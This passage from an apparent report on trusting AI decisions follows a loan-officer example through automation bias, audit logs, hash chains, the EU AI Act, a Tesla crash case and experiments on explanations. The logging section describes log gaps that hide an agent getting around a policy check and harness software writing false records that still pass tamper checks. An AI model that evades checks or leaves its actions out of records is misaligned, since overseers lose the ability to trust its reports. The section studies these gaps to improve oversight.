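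People's judgment also didn't improve detectably over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were correct. They only rated the system and made no decisions, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would lead anyone to reject a wrong diagnosis. The loan officer is in a similar position if she approves loans and never learns how they turned out. Regular reports on the outcomes of her past cases might help her more than a longer model card, though neither experiment tested this.

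### The organisation around the model

Military writers argue that much of the trust people place in a model is trust in the organisation around it. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, divide a commander's trust into five parts: the decision to use AI for a given purpose, the data, the processing, the output, and the wider organisation. They treat total trust as the product of the five, so it is zero if trust in any one part is zero. The last part, which they call arguably the most critical, is confidence that the organisation has adapted its structure, training and checks to the technology.

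Different units may then respond differently to the same system. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that a unit's culture affects whether its members accept an algorithm's conclusion uncritically, follow their own intuition, or ask someone higher up the chain of command. It found that US defence research paid little direct attention to this. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. Most of the effort went into making the systems themselves more transparent and reliable.

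Neither publication measures how much the organisation matters compared with the model, and multiplying kinds of trust is a metaphor, since they have no units. But the argument fits a bank well. An officer who thinks a score is wrong will behave differently if her manager welcomes questions than if he counts every override against her, and she can't learn which he does from the vendor's documents.

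Trust in people can also carry over to the things they make. Balis and O'Neill report that British military staff have high confidence in their current decision-support systems, partly because the few users helped develop them or know the people who did. Balis and O'Neill expect this confidence to fade as the systems spread to people who have never met the developers. Trust based on a system's makers can also be misplaced. For example, a hospital's good experience with Epic's record-keeping software was not evidence that the company's first sepsis model would work.

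A French case suggests a better basis for trusting the people behind a machine. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in their equipment. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from the ones it had packed, which helped to restore confidence. The story is an anecdote, which Balis and O'Neill take from an interview with a retired French colonel, but the reasoning is sound. The supervisor knew far more about the machine than the soldiers did, he now had a strong reason to keep it working, and he couldn't prepare one good parachute for himself. A bank could similarly ask its vendor to bear a share of the losses when the model understates risk. To settle claims, the bank and vendor would need a record of the model's prediction for each loan and the data it used.

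## What can a log of an AI system's actions establish afterwards?

Suppose the vendor agrees to bear part of the loss whenever its model understates a risk. Two years later, a café owner stops repaying a loan that the model had scored as a 9 per cent risk. The vendor says that the bank left out one of the café owner's debts, and that the model would otherwise have returned 18 per cent. By now the vendor has replaced the model, the café owner's file has changed, and the officer remembers nothing. The two companies need a record from the day of the decision to settle the argument.

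### What the record needs to contain

An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as email or a database, needs records similar to those for a credit model. The agent's records will be longer because it also takes actions, while a credit model only returns a number.

| | For a credit score | For an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The applicant's data, exactly as the model received them | The messages, files and web pages the agent read |
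| Version | The model, and the data its developers trained it on | The model, the software that runs it and the tools it could use |
| Instructions | The bank's limit and any other settings | The developer's standing instructions and the user's request |
| Tool calls | Any lookups, such as a credit bureau report | Each call, with its details and what came back |
| Output | The score, and any reasons on the officer's screen | What the agent wrote, and what happened as a result |
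| Human decision | Who saw the score and what they decided | Who approved the action, and exactly what they approved |
| Time | When each step happened | When each step happened |

If the vendor has kept the old model, the bank can run it on the recorded data and see whether it returns 9 per cent. This usually works for a credit model, which gives the same score to the same data. A language model's output is normally partly random, so a second run may produce a different letter. The record therefore has to include the original letter. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* also suggests giving each dataset a unique identifier, so that an investigator can trace a bad output back to the training data.

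A long log can still omit a detail an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or received. In another example, the log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked its first attempt or that a person approved the second. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell a routine email from a successful attempt to get around the rules.

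*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs usually neglect the human side of a decision. They cover inputs, outputs, errors and model versions, but many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what, or from oversight that nobody carried out. If a loan was refused, for example, it would help to know whether the loan officer made up her mind before or after she saw the system's score.

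### Detecting later edits

A record is of little use if someone can change it unnoticed after a loan goes bad. The usual safeguard is a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, even a tiny change gives a different one, and in practice nobody can write a different text that gives the same code as an existing one.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an officer approves a loan even though the score is above the bank's limit of 15 per cent. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

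| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, model returns 18% | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:09, officer sees the score | 7c1e | 04b9 |
| 3 | 10:21, officer approves the loan | 04b9 | e2d3 |

When the borrower defaults, somebody at the bank changes 18 to 12 in entry 1. The hash of that entry is now b05a, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so an auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the edit. The forger could put b05a into entry 2, but this changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the hash stored in entry 3.

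Someone who controls the whole log can also rewrite entry 3. Every link will then match, but the chain will end in a different hash, say 91f7 instead of e2d3. An auditor can detect this if someone outside the bank kept a copy of e2d3. If entry 3 were deleted instead, the two remaining entries would still match, but the outside copy would reveal the deletion. A digital signature gives similar protection if the forger doesn't have the key.

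*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring these hashes in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. This can show that a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since, but the paper leaves identity, authorisation and accountability to other controls. Such protection can add little delay. When Nian and colleagues intercepted an agent's actions and added a tamper-evident record of each, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any such protection.

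### Records that verify but mislead

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after it was written, but it can't show whether the original entries were true. In most agent systems, the program that connects the model to its tools also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one such program, aider, and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The logs from all 28 runs passed the hash chain's check because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

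Gaps also appear without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used program of the same type, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three together, the program rejected the reply and prompted the model to send just one, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues checked 365 records that they had not altered and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the record can't tell whether it is misleading.

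Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. In a study by Dai and colleagues, three language models given unaltered records of an agent's actions correctly named the software fault it had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent when given only the finished code. The researchers then altered one item in each of 115 records. One model detected 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another detected 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

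The researchers did much better when they compared the program's own record with a second one, in which separate software had logged the messages between the program and the model. Using rules fixed before the runs, they found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check this way without trusting the software that wrote it.

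For credit scores, the bank and the vendor could easily keep separate logs of the data the bank sends and the score the vendor returns. In a dispute over the café owner's loan, the two companies have opposite interests, so if both logs contain the same debts and the same 9 per cent, there is little reason to doubt them.

### Checking a claim against several records

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show how much separate records can establish. A firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. Zhao first narrows this to a claim specific enough to check, that every time the agent sent an email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a person had already approved that recipient and that attachment. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records approvals, and the firm's mail gateway records deliveries.

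- One email appears in all three records with the same recipient and attachment, and the user approved it seconds before it went out. It complied with the policy.
- For another, the agent's log shows that the user clicked to confirm in a chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email broke the policy.
- For a third, the agent's log mentions no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether this email complied.
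- The gateway shows a fourth email from the agent's account that is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it, or a person may have used the account.

The email that broke the policy is enough to disprove the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the firm would need evidence that no email went unrecorded. Zhao shows formally that the agent's own log can't provide this, because it would look the same if the agent had sent an unapproved email and left it out. Signing the log doesn't change this. The proof assumes that the gateway and approval server are accurate and outside the agent's control, which a real auditor would have to check. Even a full set of matching records doesn't show whether the person who approved an email understood what was in it.

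### Proving that a decision followed the rules

Often the records can't all be made public, because the vendor wants to keep its model secret and the bank can't publish its customers' finances. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to prove that a decision followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule or the data. It relies on a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank calculates a short code from a file and publishes it, which reveals nothing about the file's contents. If the bank later discloses the file and a matching key, anyone can confirm that the file hasn't changed since the code was published.

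For loans, the procedure would work like this:

1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its scoring rule.
2. For each application, it publishes one commitment to the applicant's data and another to the decision.
3. It also publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that applying the rule to the data gives the decision. The proof lets anyone confirm this without learning what the rule or the data are.
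4. If an applicant sues, a court can order the bank to reveal the files, and check them against the commitments.

A refused applicant who suspects that the bank invented a harsher rule for him could confirm that it used the same rule for everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this "procedural regularity". Commitments alone don't guarantee it, because the bank could commit to a meaningless file or destroy the key. A court would then know that the bank had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. The zero-knowledge proof solves much of this problem by showing, before any dispute begins, that the hidden files are consistent with each other.

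Random choices need extra care. Kroll and colleagues discuss the lottery for US diversity visas, where an official could in principle repeat the draw until the people they favored won. They propose calculating all the random numbers from one starting value, called a seed, and choosing the seed in a way that no single party can control. Anyone with the seed can then repeat the draw and get the same winners.

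A proof of this kind doesn't show that the data are correct or that the rule is a good one. If a clerk enters an income of $6,000 instead of $60,000, the bank can still prove that it applied its rule properly. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest proving further properties, such as that an applicant's score would stay the same if the gender on the form were reversed. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. For example, a rule that ignores gender but penalises career breaks would pass the reversal test and could still disadvantage many women.

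The method also covers only the steps that software carries out. If the officer makes the final decision using her own judgment, the bank has no complete rule to commit to. It could prove how the model produced 18 per cent, but not why she approved one applicant with that score and refused another.

### What European law will require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three purposes for these logs: to help identify situations where the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

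Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a credit model must work out which events to log for the three purposes.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different rule, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Banks must store the logs with the records they already keep under financial services law. Six months is very short for lending. The café owner defaulted after two years, so a bank that kept logs only for the minimum period would have no logs to show the vendor. But the logs also contain people's incomes and debts, which is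 a reason not to keep everything forever.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, under Annex I. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The technical standards are also unfinished. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would require tamper-evident records for agents. But its minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log that met the minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not to whom. Zhao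 also objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute, or who should write them.

### Vehicle data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in Miami had to decide who was responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

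The car had recorded detailed data about the crash, but the plaintiffs could not get it for years. According to a Washington Post investigation in August 2025, Tesla maintained that it didn't have the data. A hacker hired by the plaintiffs then recovered it from a chip in the wrecked car, and Tesla later told the court that it had a copy on its own servers. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data.

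The data helped establish how the crash happened, but the jury still had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bore. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Marquette Law School infers from the verdict that the jury accepted these arguments. Those arguments concern the product's design, so a record of the crash alone could not have settled them.

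In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and found that the trial evidence more than supported it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

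The plaintiffs could not use Tesla's copy of the data while it sat on a server that nobody had searched properly. Warnings can also go unused. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had alerts weeks before a serious security incident in 2026 but did not understand their significance in time. A bank that logs every score therefore needs someone to review the logs, for instance by comparing the model's predictions with the defaults that follow.

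### Does expecting to answer for a decision make people check?

If the officer knows that someone may examine her decisions later, she may take more care over them now. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on people making judgments without automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that those who had to account for their judgments processed information more thoroughly and gave less weight to whatever they learned first. Later researchers used simulated flights to study the errors people make with automation. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were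 always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of students followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

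Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used this kind of simulation to test whether accountability reduces these errors. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, checked the aid more often, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Students who expected to answer for something else, such as how quickly they responded, did not show the same improvement. A bank that judges its officers by the number of files they complete should therefore not expect accountability to make them more careful with the scores.

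The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In a similar test with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more, whatever the experimenters had told them. But the researchers only noticed this pattern afterwards, and it may mean that careful pilots also feel more responsible. The experimenters' instructions may have made little difference because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes.

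In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Wilkins asked 40 people to play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The differences in sharing and scores may therefore be due more to being observed than to expecting to give reasons.

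Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in people's work with automation. None of the experiments here used a modern credit model or a language model, and they lasted hours at most. Years may pass before anyone questions a loan officer's decision, and the prospect of a review that far off could affect her much less than an interview at the end of the session.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

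The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people may hold the wrong person accountable when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the system's operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, and so protect the reputation of the system and its makers.

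One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators received much of the blame. They had not realised that a valve was stuck open, partly because a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. A log that recorded the same signal would have made the operators look careless, because it would not have shown the valve's real position.

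The loan officer could end up in a similar position. The bank's log might show that she saw a score of 9 per cent at 10:09 and approved the loan at 10:21. It would probably not show that she had forty files to finish that day, that she could not examine the model, or that her manager penalised staff who overrode it. Anyone who read the log after the default would see her name beside the decision and might not investigate further.

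This is a good reason to be careful with blame, but not to excuse operators altogether. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, raises the opposite concern, that computer systems may weaken their users' sense of responsibility and so erode accountability. An officer who knows that the bank will always blame the model has less reason to question a score. The students in the flight simulator also did better when they had to answer for their accuracy, but they had gauges that showed the aid's mistakes. Accountability may achieve much less if the officer has nothing to check the score against.

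Courts can also divide the blame, as the jury did between McGee and Tesla. But that case is a poor test of Elish's argument, because McGee could have kept his eyes on the road and his foot off the accelerator. Cases are harder when the operator did everything the job allowed. To judge her fairly, an investigator needs records of both her decisions and her working conditions: what was on her screen, how long she had to decide, whether she could override the system, and what happened to colleagues who did. The bank holds most of this information but has little incentive to log it unless a regulator or a court is likely to ask for it.

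## Do explanations and confidence statements help people spot the AI's mistakes?

A loan officer who expects to be held accountable for a loan has a reason to look for mistakes in the model's score, but she also needs a way to find them. The bank could give her an explanation of each score or the model's confidence level. Many early studies seemed to favour explanations, because people who had them made better decisions than people who worked alone.

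Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in almost all of those studies, the AI alone did better than people with the AI's help. In one, people alone correctly classified 51 per cent of hotel reviews as genuine or fake, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. A higher score may therefore only mean that people agreed with the AI more often, as with the loan officer and the vendor's display.

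### Early experiments

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions, close to how people had scored alone in pilot tests. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

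On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score they reached 89 per cent, which was better than either they or the AI did alone. With highlighted words added, they reached 88 per cent. No type of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks, even when a person rather than a program had written the explanations.

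The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's choice tended to make participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, an explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were easy to see, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

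Rudin's remedy for opaque models is to use ones that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading a model helps people catch its errors. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted prices. Some could also see how the model worked, which was a simple sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. For the others, the model was a black box. The model used either two of the facts or all eight.

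People who could see the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs, even though most would have done better by accepting the model's prices.

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the model's workings, including the $350,000 per bathroom, were well placed to notice this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people with the black box did. The result was the same when the researchers cut all the prices to a tenth and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants.

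They suspected that the figures on the screen distracted people from unusual apartments. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people shown the workings in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants also saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared.

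The finding depends mainly on one unusual apartment, and participants earned a flat fee however well they did. Still, a bank that prints its whole scorecard beside every application may have the same problem. A one-line warning that an applicant is unlike most of the bank's borrowers might help the loan officer more.

Biased models mislead professionals too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients from written case histories and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with a map of the image areas behind each prediction. The researchers had deliberately biased other models, for instance to predict pneumonia in very old patients. Predictions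 from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the maps and by 9.1 points with them. The maps did not reduce the loss by a statistically significant amount.

### Pooled results

Any one of these results could be a quirk of its task. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, measuring effects in standard deviations so that studies with different spreads of scores could be compared. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people given AI advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

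Suppose loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. An effect of 0.52 would then mean about five more correct decisions per hundred and an effect of 0.09 about one, so most of the benefit comes from the advice itself.

Even that one extra decision is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards.

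| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to AI advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Weaker studies reported larger benefits. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), a smaller version of the analysis, had also found an effect of 0.09, but with only 14 papers the result was not significant.

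These figures measure overall accuracy, so the vendor's persuasive display would have counted as a small success even though the loan officer caught fewer errors with it. Some of the studies also gave the comparison group a confidence score with the AI's answer, which may have made explanations look less useful than they would have if that group had seen only the answer.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments on how well people and AI perform together. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference to this result.

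Explanations also affect trust less than designers often assume. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The abstract calls this "moderate", but it is weak by the scale in the paper's own text, where "moderate" starts at 0.3. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Even a larger correlation would be little evidence that explanations help people spot mistakes, because most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and people who trust a system more are not reliably better at knowing when to follow it.

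### Accuracy and confidence after an explanation

Most of the studies in these analyses used older kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words. Language models can now write fluent reasons for an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answer. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles where they had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. For each puzzle, the students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. Half of the session used written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other half used heatmaps from a specialised puzzle-solving network.

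| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, but they became more confident only after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy then fell by one percentage point, which is well within chance and so doesn't show that explanations do harm. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after they saw its explanation, so on average the explanation didn't help them recover from the AI's errors. With only 27 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

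People can also become too confident in their own work. Koch describes a larger study in which Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic questions with or without a language model. Those with the model scored about three points higher than expected without it, but overestimated their own results by about four points.

Cohen and colleagues then gave similar puzzles to 100 students in five groups. Those without help solved 24.6 per cent. The four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Also seeing written reasons, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. Students who saw written reasons corrected 16 per cent of the AI's errors and those who saw probabilities corrected 38 per cent, but the differences between the groups in correcting errors narrowly missed statistical significance.

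Their last experiment came out differently. Another 80 students answered ten LSAT questions, on which ChatGPT-5 was right six times and wrong four times.

| What the students saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
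| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. The effect was large, and the students who saw the explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent.

The study needs repeating before a bank relies on its result. Each group had only 20 students and every student saw the same ten questions, so a few unusually revealing explanations could account for much of the gain. The paper also gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. The students who did best still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

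### Showing people the evidence

Explanations may be more useful when people can check them against the source material. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this in fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the system more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

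People accepted 73 per cent of the AI's right verdicts and 36 per cent of its wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People accepted wrong verdicts 32 per cent of the time with the explanation of certainty, 39 per cent with the explanation of the verdict and 36 per cent with neither.

Participants reported using the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies of language models that linked to their sources, only 10 to 28 per cent of people followed the links. In this study the documents opened beside the claim, which may have made reading them seem like less work.

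Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. In the group without an explanation, 83 per cent of people opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with one. Reading less saves time if the explanation is accurate, but an inaccurate explanation may lead people away from the documents that would show it is wrong. In this experiment, the people who read less did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

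Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence helped people evaluate the system successfully. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison group without the documents. The documents also had no named sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, which is a poor test of whether the numbers are true.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. On one type of question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations that referred to evidence, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers, which would require knowing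 the right one, would have given a right answer 78 per cent of the time.

Teams were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, an AI system agreed with the players and reported 95 per cent confidence, while another disagreed and reported 80 per cent. After the players read both explanations, one said they trusted the second system's citation more because it referred to the text of the question. The team switched to the second system's answer, which was correct.

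The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the 12 per cent may have another cause. Systems that found relevant clues may also have answered easier questions or been right more often. Players seldom gave explanations as their reason for revising an answer. An observer who watched recordings of the tournaments attributed 55 per cent of revisions to agreement between the AI systems, 35 per cent to the players' own knowledge and only 4 per cent to explanations.

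Gor and colleagues also compared the features of the explanations players chose with those of the correct ones. A language model rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and this rating alone could distinguish right answers from wrong ones 76 per cent of the time. Players' choices had more to do with whether an explanation contained quotations and how closely its wording resembled the question's. Citing evidence from the question was the only leading feature that predicted both correct answers and players' choices.

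### Confidence statements

The officer could use a confidence statement to decide which files to spend more time on. For this to work, the model has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and she has to receive that information in a form she can use.

A language model computes probabilities as it writes, but its users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information is lost this way. They treated the probability a model gave to its own answer as its confidence, then showed people the answer with the model's written explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across the experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Google's PaLM 2.

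The models assigned a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and ranged from a single sentence with no reasons to a paragraph of 60 words or more. People responded strongly to the wording, and were more confident in the answer the surer the model sounded. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they rated the right answer higher 54 per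 cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only a statement of how sure the model was.

The wording of these explanations was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to fit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's ratings were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

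Participants' own answers were no more accurate, however. The questions covered specialist subjects, and most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33 per cent of the time and the model's was right 39 per cent of the time. A loan officer may be able to do more with a warning. If the model is unsure about a self-employed baker, the officer can ask for two more years of accounts or pass the file to a colleague who knows the trade.

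The models in that study are old, but poor confidence figures are still a problem. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability. That may be why students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers. On the visual puzzles, the specialised network spread its probabilities more widely, and the students who saw them had the highest score of any group, though not by a significant margin.

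Confidence figures from different AI systems may not be comparable either. In one quiz question from Gor and colleagues, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. When teams based a revision on confidence scores, they were right only 52 per cent of the time. A bank that buys one model for credit risk and another for fraud would have to check both against past cases before showing their confidence figures side by side.

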